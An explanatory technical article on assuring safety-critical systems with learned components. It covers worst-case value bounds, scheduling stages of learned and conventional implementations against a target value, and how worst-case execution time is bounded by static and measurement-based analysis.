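# Guaranteeing a minimum output value from learned components in safety-critical systems

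## What is a learned component, and what does certifying a system that contains one involve?

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure people or damage property or the environment. Examples include airliner flight controls, reactor shutdown systems, anti-lock brakes and hospital ventilators. Engineers have built such systems from conventional hardware and software for decades, with a good safety record. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), at the 2022 fatality risk for commercial jets, a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. Since 2012, when a deep neural network far outperformed earlier methods at recognising objects in photographs, designers have also wanted to use machine-learned parts in these systems, largely so that cars, aircraft and robots can work in surroundings that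 nobody has fully mapped. The difficulty is showing beforehand that such a part will perform well enough every time.

No system is perfectly safe, so safety engineers call a system safe when its risk is below the level that society will tolerate. Risk combines how often a harm occurs with how severe it is. A team usually lists the hazards, estimates the likelihood and severity of each, designs safeguards, writes down what each safeguard must do, then builds and tests the system against those requirements. The team gathers the results into an assurance case (often called a "safety case"), a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Many industries require certification, a formal approval based on such evidence. Because approval comes before deployment, the argument has to rest on what engineers can establish in advance.

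### One in a billion per hour

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, covers the worst airliner failures, those that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Such a failure must be "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it to happen even once in the combined operating life of all aircraft of that type. Its average probability must be on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. This average is the predicted number of occurrences across the whole fleet divided by all the hours those aircraft will ever fly. For example, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, accumulates 90 million hours. A failure with a rate of exactly one in a billion per hour would have roughly a 9 percent chance of happening at least once in that time.

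The figure comes from rough estimates that British regulators working on Concorde made in the 1960s. They put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of them came from the aircraft's systems, which left one per ten million hours for all system failures together. They then assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred distinct catastrophic failure conditions and divided that rate equally among them. The FAA keeps the number because aircraft designed under it have proved acceptably safe, and treats it as a guideline that supplements engineering judgment.

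Under the same guidance, no single failure may be catastrophic, with narrow exceptions. The guidance also notes that exhaustive testing may be impossible for complex systems, because nobody can list every state they might enter. Manufacturers of such systems can instead rely on "development assurance", a planned and documented effort to find and correct errors in the requirements, design and implementation. Development assurance works only if there are written requirements to check the design against, and this condition is hard to meet for learned components.

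### Code with a specification, and code without one

A specification is a precise statement of which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. For example, the specification for a conventional braking routine might require it to return the car's stopping distance to within half a metre, for every speed up to 130 km/h and every level of road grip in a stated range. A programmer writes code to meet the specification, and a reviewer can trace each part of the code back to it.

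A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data. The usual term is learning-enabled component, or LEC. *Assured Autonomy*, a programme page from the US defence research agency DARPA, defines the term broadly enough to include image classifiers, learned controllers and components that keep learning during use. To train an image classifier, people first label a large collection of pictures ("pedestrian", "cyclist"). An algorithm then adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside a neural network to reduce the loss, a score of the network's errors on those pictures. The loss rarely reaches zero, and even a loss of zero would not guarantee that the network classifies the camera's next picture correctly.

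Nobody in this process writes down what a pedestrian looks like in pixels, and it is not clear how anyone could. The National Academies say the training examples take the place of the written specification but will always be incomplete, because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. A learned component must still meet the same functional-safety standards as any other part, according to *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023), although deriving a safety specification for it is "far from trivial".

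### A vehicle that checks its path

Baruah, Burns and Griffin (2022), in *Functional Uncertainty in Real-Time Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a moving vehicle that must repeatedly confirm, by a deadline each time, that the path ahead is free of hazards. It can use several components, some of them learned, which work on data from cameras, radar, lidar (ranging by laser), microphones or other vehicles. Each component returns either "hazard" or "clear".

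If a component outputs "hazard", the vehicle stops as fast as it safely can. A "clear" output comes with an uncertainty estimate, and the vehicle runs more components, one at a time, until the combined uncertainty falls below a fixed threshold. If the deadline arrives first, an emergency handler takes over and may stop the vehicle.

A false "clear" is worse than a false "hazard". *Scheduling Classifiers for Real-Time Hazard Perception Considering Functional Uncertainty* (Abdelzaher, Baruah and colleagues, 2023) places a strict limit on the probability of a false "clear" because it is a safety concern. It treats a false "hazard" as a loss of service quality, since the vehicle brakes unnecessarily.

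On ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, the National Academies count a 5 percent error rate as excellent, whereas established software methods let critical subsystems reach failure rates below one in a billion. If the vehicle in the illustration checks its path ten times a second, or 36,000 times an hour, a 5 percent error rate would mean 1,800 wrong answers every hour. The aviation figure of one in a billion hours would allow one wrong answer in 36 trillion checks.

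This comparison is crude. Naming the object in a photograph is a different task from deciding whether something is in the way, and the airliner figure does not apply to cars. Also, when the system gives an answer every tenth of a second, one wrong "clear" among many correct answers may do no harm. Correcting for these differences would remove some of the twelve orders of magnitude between the two rates, but hardly all of them. The committee sees essentially no prospect of statistical learning alone bridging the gap.

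### Unpredictable time and unpredictable quality

Two things about each check are uncertain before it runs: how long it will take, and how good the answer will be.

Engineers have long had methods for the first. The worst-case execution time (WCET) of a program is the longest time it can take on given hardware. In practice the term usually refers to an upper bound on that time, which engineers obtain with specialised tools and measurements. A bound is safe if no execution violates it, and tight if it is close to the true extreme. If a path check takes at most 48 milliseconds, a bound of 50 is safe and tight. A bound of 45 is unsafe, and a bound of 500 is safe but so loose that the designer may have to buy a faster processor than the check needs. Engineers have comparable techniques for energy consumption.

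Learned components often make the timing question easier. Many neural networks consist of a known number of layers of matrix arithmetic, so the processor performs nearly the same operations whatever the picture shows. Agrawal, Baruah and Burns (2020), in *The Safe and Effective Use of Learning-Enabled Components in Safety-Critical Systems*, note that such networks have very predictable running times. A network may take 30 milliseconds to process either a clear view at noon or a wet windscreen at dusk, yet give the right answer for the first and the wrong answer for the second. They call this unpredictability in the output functional, because it concerns the component's job, and observe that the safety-critical systems community has studied it much less than unpredictability in timing.

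Agrawal and colleagues attach a number to quality so that they can reason about it the way engineers reason about time. The value of one execution of a component measures how much that execution contributes to what the system must achieve. In their model, the values of successive steps add up, and the target value is the least total at which the computation counts as correct, and therefore safe.

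For the vehicle, a convenient scale gives one point for every factor of ten by which a component cuts the chance that "clear" is wrong. A component that is wrong at most once in a thousand times earns three points, and a system that may be wrong at most once in a billion times has a target value of nine. Baruah and colleagues work with three invented components, which look like this on the points scale:

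| Component | Running time (units) | Worst-case value bound | Typical value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The worst-case value bound is a number, fixed before deployment, that the value never falls below in any permitted execution. The typical value is a higher number that the value reaches in all but rare, pathological executions, such as when a low sun shines straight into the lens while a white lorry crosses the road. Agrawal and colleagues suggest estimating the typical value by running the component under a wide range of ordinary conditions and taking the smallest value measured, not the average. The worst-case bound would instead come from a rigorous proof under pessimistic assumptions.

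With these numbers, B and C together guarantee nine points after seven units of time, whatever happens. A and B will typically reach nine after only five units, but they guarantee no more than seven points, so a designer who relied on them alone would miss the target in exactly the rare cases that matter. (Adding the points assumes that the components make their mistakes independently of one another. Real components often do not.)

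"Safe" and "tight" also apply to value, but in the opposite direction. A safe bound is at or below the smallest value the component can produce. A useful bound must be both safe and reasonably tight. On the points scale, zero is always a safe bound, but it is useless because guaranteed values of zero can never add up to nine.

### Which executions count

A worst-case value bound must hold for every permitted execution, so the system needs a stated operating domain, which is the range of conditions in which it may work. For example, a driving system might be permitted to operate only on motorways, by day and in good weather. The system should refuse to run outside its domain, so it needs a way to detect when it has left it, such as when fog forms. The National Academies point out that if the detector is itself a learned component, it too will sometimes be wrong.

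A learned component can also fail inside its operating domain because of distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train or test it and the data it receives in use. A classifier that learned stop signs from clean, well-lit photographs will have trouble with signs in harsh weather, even if its designers listed harsh weather as permitted. The National Academies also give a medical example in which developers train an imaging system on patients at a university hospital, and a hospital serving mainly veterans or rural patients then installs it. Training tends to trade worse results on rare cases for better results on common ones, so the error rate rises when the rare cases become common. The committee concludes that this is partly why current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards, and that designers must rework them to maintain a verified level of accuracy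 throughout the operating domain.

### Who took up the problem

Publicly funded work on assurance for learned components grew quickly in the late 2010s. DARPA launched its Assured Autonomy programme in August 2017. Route Fifty's *Self-improvement for autonomous systems* (2017) reported that the programme sought "continual assurance", meaning safety evidence that engineers assemble at design time and update while the system operates. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes the first results, including a small test aircraft at Boeing that detected and steered around an obstacle while taxiing, and stopped when something obscured its camera. The programme's manager, Sandeep Neema, said important work remained before such technology would be eligible for real-world deployment.

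In Britain, the University of York's *The Assuring Autonomy International Programme* describes a £12 million programme that ran from 2018 to 2023 and funded 26 demonstrator projects. The money came from the university and Lloyd's Register Foundation, though several papers in the field wrongly name the insurer Lloyd's of London. The university and the foundation continued the work through the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, a £10 million partnership launched in spring 2024.

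The idea of bounding output quality came from a smaller group of real-time systems specialists at Washington University in St. Louis and at York, who usually prove that programs meet their deadlines. They first set out the approach in a 2020 conference paper, Agrawal, Burns and colleagues' *Minimizing Execution Duration in the Presence of Learning-Enabled Components*. In a longer paper later that year, Agrawal and colleagues called for tools to put a lower bound on the value of a learned component, as existing tools put an upper bound on its running time.

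## Why does a safety argument need a guaranteed minimum value?

Agrawal and colleagues came to the idea of a value bound while working on a scheduling problem. They wanted a system to use learned components where these save time, and they also wanted to prove before deployment that the results would always be good enough. Engineers usually cannot supply the number that this proof requires for each learned component.

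### Stages, alternatives and a target

The system in their model runs a fixed sequence of stages. Each stage has several implementations, some learned and some conventional, and the system runs exactly one of them. For example, one stage of an image-processing program might count the people in a picture and the next might classify them, with a choice at each stage between a fast neural network and a slower conventional algorithm. Nobody knows how long an execution will take or what value it will yield until it ends. The system should finish as soon as possible while ensuring that the stages' combined value reaches the target.

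Before deployment, the designer describes each implementation by its worst-case value bound, its typical value and its worst-case execution time (WCET). Established tools can supply the WCET, but not the worst-case value bound of a learned component. Agrawal and colleagues call for tools that can. They concede that this will take a large concerted effort from the safety-critical systems community, but they "don't really see any other path" to using learned components safely and effectively.

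Engineers must verify the system before it runs, when there are no outputs to inspect, so they can only use statements that hold for every permitted execution. An average is not enough, because a component with an average value of 9 may still yield 1 in some executions, and nobody can say beforehand which ones. To conclude that a sum always reaches 10, the engineers need a guaranteed minimum for each term.

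### A two-stage example

Agrawal and colleagues illustrate the model with five abstract implementations and a target value of 10. Here, P is the first stage and Q is the second.

| Implementation | Worst-case value bound | Typical value | WCET |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 6 | 7 | 30 |
| P2 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Q1 | 7 | 8 | 50 |
| Q2 | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| Q3 | 3 | 6 | 10 |

If the designer has to fix both choices in advance, three of the six possible combinations guarantee the target. P1 with Q1 guarantees 13 points in at most 80 time units, P2 with Q1 guarantees 11 in 60, and P1 with Q2 guarantees exactly 10 in 50. The other combinations guarantee only 9, 8 or 7. A designer who plans for the worst case therefore picks P1 and Q2, with a guaranteed delay of 50. This plan requires no measurements while the system runs.

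A system can do better if it can measure the value it has obtained after the first stage. Suppose it starts with P2. Typically P2 yields at least 6 points after 10 time units, so the system needs at most 4 more. Q2 guarantees 4, so the system runs Q2 and finishes after 30. If conditions are atypical and P2 yields only its guaranteed 4, the system needs 6 more. It then runs Q1, which guarantees 7, and still meets the target, finishing after 60.

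When 4 points remain, the system may not use Q3, because Q3 guarantees only 3. This holds even though Q3 is twice as fast as Q2 and typically yields 6. The designer can use typical values only to choose among options that are already safe.

The typical-case plan is better for some applications but not others. Starting with P1 and measuring its value would take 40 time units in typical conditions and 50 otherwise, compared with 30 and 60 for P2. If atypical conditions are equally likely for both, P2 is faster on average as long as they occur less than half the time. But a deadline of 55 would rule out P2, which could take 60. This model does not include deadlines, and its only objective is a small delay. In their shorter paper from earlier in 2020, Agrawal and colleagues say that there is no single good answer to which case a designer should plan for.

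### The safety check and the two tables

For longer computations, the designer needs a general rule for deciding what is safe. Let G(i) be the largest total value that the designer can guarantee from stage i to the end. It is the sum of each remaining stage's highest worst-case value bound, including stage i's. In the example, G(2) is 7, from Q1, and G(1) is 13, from P1 and Q1. G(3) is zero because no stage follows the second.

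A computation is feasible if G(1) is at least the target value. Here G(1) is 13 and the target is 10, so the computation is feasible. If G(1) were below the target, no choice of implementations could guarantee the target.

While the system runs, a similar check applies before each stage. Let r be the value still needed. An implementation of stage i with worst-case value bound v is safe to run if

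v + G(i+1) ≥ r

At the start, r is 10, and both P1 (6 + 7 = 13) and P2 (4 + 7 = 11) pass. If P2 then yields 6, r falls to 4. Q1 and Q2 pass, and Q3 fails because 3 + 0 is less than 4.

A system that obeys this check always reaches its target if the bounds are true. If the value still needed before stage i, r, is at most G(i), the implementation with the highest bound passes. Any passing implementation with bound v yields at least v, so the value still needed afterwards is at most r − v. The check ensures that r − v is at most G(i+1), so the same reasoning applies to the next stage. After the last stage, the value still needed is at most zero.

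To pick the fastest safe implementation, Agrawal and colleagues use dynamic programming, a technique that works backwards from the last step of a problem and stores the answers. Let W(i, r) be the shortest time that the designer can guarantee from stage i onwards when the system still needs value r. For an implementation with WCET c,

W(i, r) = the minimum, over the safe implementations of stage i, of c + W(i+1, r − v)

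After the last stage, W is zero if the system needs no more value and infinite if it does. The table for typical conditions, T, follows almost the same rule. With u as the typical value,

T(i, r) = the minimum, over the safe implementations of stage i, of c + T(i+1, r − u)

The typical value affects only the estimate of what remains to be done. The set of safe implementations still depends on v.

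For the second stage of the example, both tables contain the same entries:

| Value still needed | Fastest safe choice | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Q3 | 10 |
| 4 | Q2 | 20 |
| 5 to 7 | Q1 | 50 |
| 8 or more | none | none |

The first stage now takes one comparison, between P1 and P2. In the worst case, P1 leaves 4 points to find, for a total time of 30 + 20 = 50, and P2 leaves 6, for a total of 10 + 50 = 60. In typical conditions, P1 leaves 3, for a total of 30 + 10 = 40, and P2 leaves 4, for a total of 10 + 20 = 30. P1 is therefore the better choice under the worst-case table, and P2 under the typical-case table.

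The tables matter because trying every combination soon becomes impractical. Two alternatives in each of 30 stages give about a billion combinations. Agrawal and colleagues show that the scheduling problem is NP-hard, meaning that an algorithm that solved every case in polynomial time could also solve a large family of well-known hard problems. Their proof uses the multiple-choice knapsack problem, where the task is to pick one item from each of several classes so that the total profit reaches a target and the total weight stays within a limit. If each class becomes a stage, with profit as value and weight as time, any general scheduling method also solves the knapsack problem.

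The tables nonetheless work well when the target value is a modest whole number. Many combinations of early choices leave the same value still to be reached, so they share the same best way to continue. With m alternatives per stage, n stages and a target value of V, filling in a table takes time proportional to m × n × V. Computer scientists call this pseudo-polynomial because the time grows with V itself rather than with its number of digits. A target of ten million needs a table a million times larger than a target of ten. Engineers fill in the tables before deployment, so the running system only looks up one entry per stage.

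### If the bound is wrong

Suppose P2 yields 2, although it was supposed to yield at least 4. The system still needs 8 points, and Q1 guarantees only 7, so no schedule can restore the guarantee. Q1 typically yields 8, so the total may still reach 10, but the safety argument cannot rely on typical behaviour when conditions have just turned out to be worse than anyone allowed for.

A smaller error would have done no harm. If P2 had yielded 3, Q1 would have supplied the other 7. Starting with P2 leaves a margin of one point, and starting with P1 leaves a margin of three if the system measures the result. A designer could build in a larger margin by aiming above the target, but would need to know how far the stated bound can be wrong to choose the margin's size. A limit on that error is itself a worst-case value bound.

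Errors in the other numbers matter less. If the typical value of P2 is too optimistic, the computation takes 60 time units where the designer expected 30, but still meets its target. If P1 overruns its WCET, the result is late but good. Agrawal and colleagues likewise say that a bad rule for choosing implementations wastes time, but the result stays correct as long as the worst-case value bounds are true. In a system with a hard deadline, however, lateness is also unsafe, so the WCET matters as much as the value bound.

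One could always enter a bound of zero for a learned component. If P2 had a bound of zero, it would fail the safety check, since 0 + 7 is less than 10, and the system could never use it, however good its typical value. If the target were 7 instead of 10, P2 would pass, because Q1 could supply all of it. Under this model, the system can use a learned component without a useful bound only where later stages can guarantee everything that is still needed.

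### How much time the typical-case plan saves

Agrawal and colleagues estimated the savings by simulating randomly generated components instead of real ones. Each stage had one conventional and one learned implementation. The learned implementation's worst-case value bound was no higher than the conventional one's, but its typical value was two to ten times its own bound. For each setting, they generated 100 instances and compared the average time different methods took.

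Plans made for the worst case took 17 to 78 percent longer than plans made for the typical case. Agrawal and colleagues also tried three simple "greedy" rules, which choose a safe implementation at each stage without consulting a table. The best rule picked the implementation with the highest typical value per unit of time, and took at most 14 percent longer than the typical-case plan. Always picking the highest guaranteed value took roughly two to six times as long as that plan, and always picking the fastest safe implementation took about five to six and a half times as long.

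They describe this evaluation as brief, somewhat cursory and "at best, very preliminary". The size of the savings partly reflects the set-up. Every simulated implementation yielded exactly its typical value, so the runs never included the atypical conditions in which the typical-case plan is slower. They also assumed the large gap between worst-case and typical values rather than measuring it in learned components.

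The simple rules ranked differently in the shorter paper's simulations. Agrawal and colleagues used ten stages with five implementations each, and ran every instance 500 times with times and values varying at random. Picking the fastest safe implementation came close to the optimum, while picking the one with the most value per unit of time did poorly on one of the two kinds of workload. A designer therefore cannot tell from these papers which simple rule would suit real components. The simulations also don't provide evidence about safety, because the artificial components were designed to obey their bounds. Both papers say that checking whether real learned components fit the model is continuing work.

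### Typical-case analysis

The practice of optimising for typical conditions while guarding against the worst comes from research on timing. In *Formal Analysis of Sporadic Overload in Real-Time Systems* (2012), Quinton, Hanke and Ernst studied tasks that run at regular intervals but occasionally receive extra requests. They calculated one bound on the response time with the extra requests and a second bound without them. They then used a limit on how often extra requests can arrive to derive a limit on how often a task's response time can exceed the second bound.

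In one test on data from a vehicle's running gear, 12 tasks shared one processor. For a low-priority task that ran every 10 milliseconds, the worst-case bound on its response time was 8.6 milliseconds. Leaving out about 0.4 percent of the requests to one other task cut the bound to 4.3 milliseconds, close to the longest recorded response of 4.1 milliseconds. At most 7 of any 163 consecutive runs could exceed the 4.3-millisecond bound.

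Agrawal and colleagues adopted the pair of bounds but not the limit on exceptions, so their model doesn't restrict how often P2 may yield less than 6. A vehicle in persistent fog might need 60 time units for every check all morning, and the guarantee of 30 "under typical conditions" would still formally hold. The target value is guaranteed either way, but a buyer who cares about speed would want to know how common typical conditions are. They suggest using the smallest result in a large set of measurements as the typical value, but this doesn't establish how often typical conditions occur.

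### Quality that improves with time

Real-time engineers traded quality for time long before anyone put neural networks into vehicles. The best-known method is imprecise computation. *Algorithms for scheduling imprecise computations* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 1991) describes it as a way to avoid missed deadlines by delivering a rougher but still usable answer when there is no time to compute the exact one. The designer divides each task into a mandatory part, which must finish for the result to be usable, and an optional part, which refines the result if time allows.

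Feng and Liu (1997), in *Algorithms for Scheduling Real-Time Tasks with Input Error and End-to-End Deadlines*, give the example of Newton's method, which finds the root of an equation by repeatedly improving a guess. The mandatory part might bring the guess to within 10 percent of the true root, and the optional part to within 0.1 percent.

If the designer knows how long the mandatory part of such a task can take, the scheduler can guarantee a minimum quality by reserving that much time. This works for Newton's method because the algorithm improves its answer as it runs, and mathematicians understand how its error shrinks. It doesn't work for a typical image classifier. The classifier runs a fixed series of operations, so extra time doesn't change its output.

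*Competitive on-line scheduling of imprecise computations*, by Baruah and Hickey, addresses this older problem. It studies schedulers designed to collect as much value as possible without information about which tasks will arrive later. It proves that in general such a scheduler may do arbitrarily worse than one that has full information about future tasks. In the 2020 model, the stages are known in advance, but the value each will yield is uncertain.

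### Whether values add up

The 2020 model adds the values of the stages, but Feng and Liu had already found that the stages in a chain of tasks often affect one another. In video compression, speech recognition and radar tracking, the quality of a result depends on the quality of the input as well as on the time spent. A poor result from one task can lengthen the mandatory part of the next. For example, Newton's method needs more steps to come within 10 percent if its starting guess is bad enough. In the extreme case, which Feng and Liu call a fatal effect, the later task can never produce an acceptable result, however long it runs.

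In a vehicle, the first stage might detect objects and the second predict where each detected object will move. If the first stage misses a cyclist, the second cannot make up for the omission, however accurate its predictions are. Yet in an additive model, a high value in the second stage can offset a very low one in the first.

Agrawal and colleagues recognise that earlier stages may influence later ones. They argue that their framework still applies, because worst-case value bounds and the feasibility test keep their meaning. That is correct, but each bound must then hold for the worst input an earlier stage may pass on, which can lower the bound considerably. Suppose Q1 yields 7 only if the first stage has yielded at least 6, and may otherwise yield just 3. Its worst-case value bound drops from 7 to 3, so the most the second stage can guarantee is now 4, from Q2. P2 fails the safety check,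 since 4 + 4 is less than 10. The system has to start with P1, and the typical delay rises from 30 to 40. If Q2 were equally sensitive to bad input, the computation might not be feasible.

Adding values also requires the right kind of numbers. Value-based scheduling, in which a scheduler compares numerical values to choose what to run, is older than the 2020 papers. *Value-Based Scheduling in Real-Time Database Systems* (Haritsa, Carey and Livny, 1993) considers databases in which each transaction has a value that reflects the expected return if it finishes on time, and the system tries to maximise the sum. Errors in these values reduce the return, but errors matter much more when whether a vehicle is safe is judged from the sum.

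Burns, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, had long studied how engineers should arrive at such numbers. In *The Meaning and Role of Value in Scheduling Flexible Real-Time Systems*, Burns, Prasad and colleagues (2000) were surprised by how little attention designers of schedulers had paid to assigning values. They distinguished ordinal values, which only rank the options, from cardinal values, where the size of the differences is also meaningful. In *The valid use of utility in adaptive real-time systems*, Prasad, Burns and Atkins (2003) showed that the way a scheduler uses values must match the assumptions made when assigning them.

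In the two-stage example, if an engineer had only ranked the components, scores of 7, 5, 4 and 3 would express the ranking as well as 7, 6, 4 and 3. But P1's score would drop from 6 to 5, so P1 with Q2 would total 9 and miss the target, although the components had not changed. The sums are meaningful only if a point stands for the same amount of safety in every stage.

The points scale for the vehicle's path check has this property if the components make their mistakes independently, because the underlying probabilities then multiply. Many other tasks have no obvious scale. *A Value-Based Scheduling Approach for Real-Time Autonomous Vehicle Control* (Prasad and Burns, 2000) derives values for a vehicle's services from engineering judgement and a domain expert's answers. Such values may be good enough for ranking services when computing power runs short, but it is much harder to see how an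 expert's judgement could support a statement such as "never less than 4".

### Whether the system can observe its value

The typical-case plan also relies on a measurement after each stage, and it fails if that measurement is too high. Suppose P2 yields 4 points, as guaranteed, but the monitor reports 6. The system calculates that it needs 4 more and runs Q2, which yields 4. The total is 8, two points short of the target, even though every component met its bound.

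The monitor can report less value than was obtained, since that only wastes time, but it must never report more. This is easy for some kinds of value. A robot can measure how far it has moved, and a program can check an approximate root by putting it back into the equation. For a classifier, the value depends on whether the answer is right, and checking that independently is usually about as hard as classifying the picture. In the vehicle illustration, each component estimates its own uncertainty, and an overconfident estimate would cause the monitor to overstate the value.

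A designer who does not trust the monitor can rely only on each stage's worst-case value bound. The system then has to use P1 and Q2, with a delay of 50. The improvement from 50 to 30 therefore depends entirely on the monitor, so a safety argument for the faster plan has to cover the monitor as well as the components. Agrawal and colleagues assume that monitoring is possible and do not discuss how to assure it.

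### Is there really no other path?

Three years later, two of the three authors explored an alternative. In *The Safe and Effective Use of Low-Assurance Predictions in Safety-Critical Systems* (2023), Agrawal, Baruah and colleagues accept that most widely used learned components cannot provide guarantees strong enough for safety verification. They let such a component influence how efficiently a system works, but ensure that the system's safety does not depend on it.

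The paper's simplest example is a processor that has to finish a job by a deadline while using little energy. Running faster uses more power, so the safe and economical choice is a steady speed just high enough to finish the longest possible job on time. Suppose the job takes at most 10 units of work, the deadline is at time 10, and power grows with the square of the speed. A learned component predicts that this job will need only 5 units, and the designer accepts at most 20 percent more energy than the steady speed would use. The paper's formula then lets the processor start at about 0.71 of the steady speed and, if the job is still unfinished at time 7, speed up to about 1.7 times the steady speed. This saves about 29 percent of the energy if the prediction is right. Even if the prediction is worthless, the job still meets its deadline, because the worst-case execution time (WCET) is a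 safe bound.

Some classification systems back up their learned classifiers with a slower deterministic one that was not trained. In *Accelerating Fault-Tolerant Real-Time Classification with IDK Classifiers*, Baruah and Burns assume that this deterministic classifier either makes no mistakes or handles its own mistakes. Their system accepts an answer from the learned classifiers only if enough sufficiently different ones agree on it. This guarantees a correct result only while the number of faulty classifiers stays within an assumed limit.

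These designs weaken the claim that value bounds for learned components are unavoidable. They replace the bound with a trustworthy component that can do the same job, or with a limit on how many learned components fail at once. A trustworthy component is easy to find for the processor, but not for recognising a pedestrian. In the 2023 paper, the deterministic "classifier" may include a human being, but a car at motorway speed cannot wait for a person to look at each picture. In such cases the designer still needs a bound on the learned component itself, or must show that the system as a whole behaves safely, as *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components* does.

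## How is worst-case execution time bounded, and why do its tools not bound value?

Agrawal and colleagues call for tools that bound value. Whether anyone can build them depends on how existing timing tools work, and especially on what information those timing tools need.

No tool can bound the running time of every program, because it would then solve the halting problem, and no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program ever stops. *The Worst-Case Execution-Time Problem* (Wilhelm, Engblom et al., 2008) explains that programmers of real-time systems avoid this problem by limiting every loop and recursion, so that their programs always stop.

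Static analysis calculates a bound on running time from the program's code and a model of the processor, without running the program. Testing every input is infeasible because a routine that reads four 16-bit sensor values has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and its running time also depends on what the processor was doing beforehand.

### From machine code to a bound

Suppose a radar sweep returns at most ten echoes, and a routine loops through them. The routine takes 4 processor cycles to set up and 2 to exit. Each pass through the loop handles one echo and takes 5 cycles if the echo is weak or 9 if it is strong enough to store.

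A timing tool usually starts from the compiled machine code. It divides the code into blocks of instructions that always run together and builds a control-flow graph, with arrows from each block to those that can follow it. The graph covers every path the program can take, but it may also include impossible paths, such as one on which the same echo counts as weak in one test and strong in the next. These can make the bound looser but never unsafe, because adding a path cannot lower the maximum.

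The tool then needs a limit on how many times each loop can run. To find one, it calculates the range of values each variable can hold at each point in the program. If a counter starts at zero, rises by one on every pass and ends the loop at ten, the loop runs at most ten times. Where the tool cannot work out a limit, an engineer has to supply one. Becker, Metta and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable and Precise Estimation and Debugging of the Worst-Case Execution Time*, warn that too high a limit makes the execution-time bound loose, while too low a limit can make it unsafe.

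Finding the time for each block is harder. Early analysts looked up each instruction's time in the processor's manual and added the times. Modern processors keep recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache and work on several instructions at once in a pipeline. The time for a single instruction can therefore vary by several orders of magnitude, depending on what ran before.

Timing analysis tools use abstract interpretation, which follows the program using descriptions of sets of possible processor states instead of one state at a time. For example, suppose one branch of a program leaves items A and B in the cache, another leaves B and C, and the two branches then rejoin. The analysis records only B as certain to be cached at that point, so an access to B is definitely fast, but an access to A or C may be slow.

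The analysis gives a tighter bound if it treats different situations separately. Suppose a loop runs 100 times, and only the first pass has to fetch data from slow memory. If that pass takes 10 cycles and each of the others takes 5, the loop takes 505 cycles, but assuming 10 cycles for every pass gives a bound of 1,000.

On many processors, it is unsafe to assume the slow outcome wherever the analysis leaves a doubt. Wilhelm and colleagues describe a case on the Motorola ColdFire 5307, which fetches instructions along one side of a branch before it has evaluated the branch's condition. If it picks the wrong side, it has to undo the work, and the useless instructions have displaced useful ones from the cache. A slow memory access just before the branch can prevent the wrong fetch, so the program finishes sooner with the delay than without it. On processors with such "timing anomalies", the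 analysis has to follow both the fast and the slow outcome.

The last step is to find the longest path. Most tools do this with integer linear programming, a general method for maximising a sum when the unknowns are whole numbers and must obey linear constraints. The unknowns here are the numbers of times that each block runs. For the radar routine, the solver maximises

4 × setup + 5 × weak + 9 × strong + 2 × exit

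where setup and exit both equal 1, and weak + strong is at most 10. An engineer who knows that the routine has room to store only three strong echoes, and skips the storing step after that, can add the constraint that strong is at most 3.

| Block | Cycles per run | Runs in the worst case | Runs with at most 3 strong echoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Weak echo | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| Strong echo | 9 | 10 | 3 |
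| Exit | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total cycles** | | **96** | **68** |

Without the extra constraint, the routine has 2,047 possible paths, one for each sequence of up to ten weak and strong echoes. The solver can find the true maximum without listing them all, but this can take very long for large programs. Analysts cannot use quick approximate methods instead, because an answer below the maximum may be an unsafe bound.

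The result also depends on the limits being right. If the radar can return twelve echoes, the routine may take 78 cycles, which exceeds the supposed bound of 68.

Commercial tools such as aiT and Bound-T work broadly this way. Space Systems Finland first developed Bound-T for checking spacecraft software. Both tools need a model of the processor, and Wilhelm and colleagues point out that manufacturers generally don't disclose enough detail to build one and confirm that it is accurate. Comparing a model's predictions with measurements can reveal errors but can't prove that there are none. A static WCET bound is therefore a guarantee about the program on a modelled processor.

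### Measuring instead of modelling

When Wilhelm and colleagues wrote their survey, most of industry ran the program on a set of test cases and recorded the longest time. That time is usually below the true WCET. If every test of the radar routine has at most six echoes, with at most one of them strong, the longest recorded time is 40 cycles.

Hybrid methods measure each block separately and calculate the total from the control-flow graph. They would give 68 cycles for the radar routine even if no test included ten echoes. But the total is a safe bound only if each block was measured under its own worst conditions, including the worst initial contents of the cache. On a complex processor, those conditions may be impossible to identify, and the result is then only an estimate. An estimate may be enough for a system that can tolerate an occasional late answer.

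*Machine Learning-based Hybrid Worst-Case Resource Analysis for Embedded Software and Neural Networks* (Huybrechts, 2022) replaces the measurements with a trained model that predicts an upper limit for each block. This helps designers spot problems before they have the hardware, but a prediction can be too low. Statistical methods, such as the one in *Worst-Case Convergence Time of ML Algorithms via Extreme Value Theory* (2024), extrapolate from measured times to rarer, longer ones.

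### Multicore processors and GPUs

All of these methods work best when a program has the processor to itself. On a multicore chip, several cores usually share a cache and a route to main memory, so a program on one core can displace another program's data from the cache at almost any moment.

Checking every possible cache conflict between cores at every point in a program takes too long. Faster analyses therefore overestimate how much interference one access by another core can cause, according to *Tight Cache Contention Analysis for WCET Estimation on Multicore Systems* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). The paper presents an analysis that accounts for how recently the program used each item and how often the other core accesses the cache. On a standard set of test programs, it cut the estimated interference by 52 percent on average, and the worst-case execution time estimates by 9 percent.

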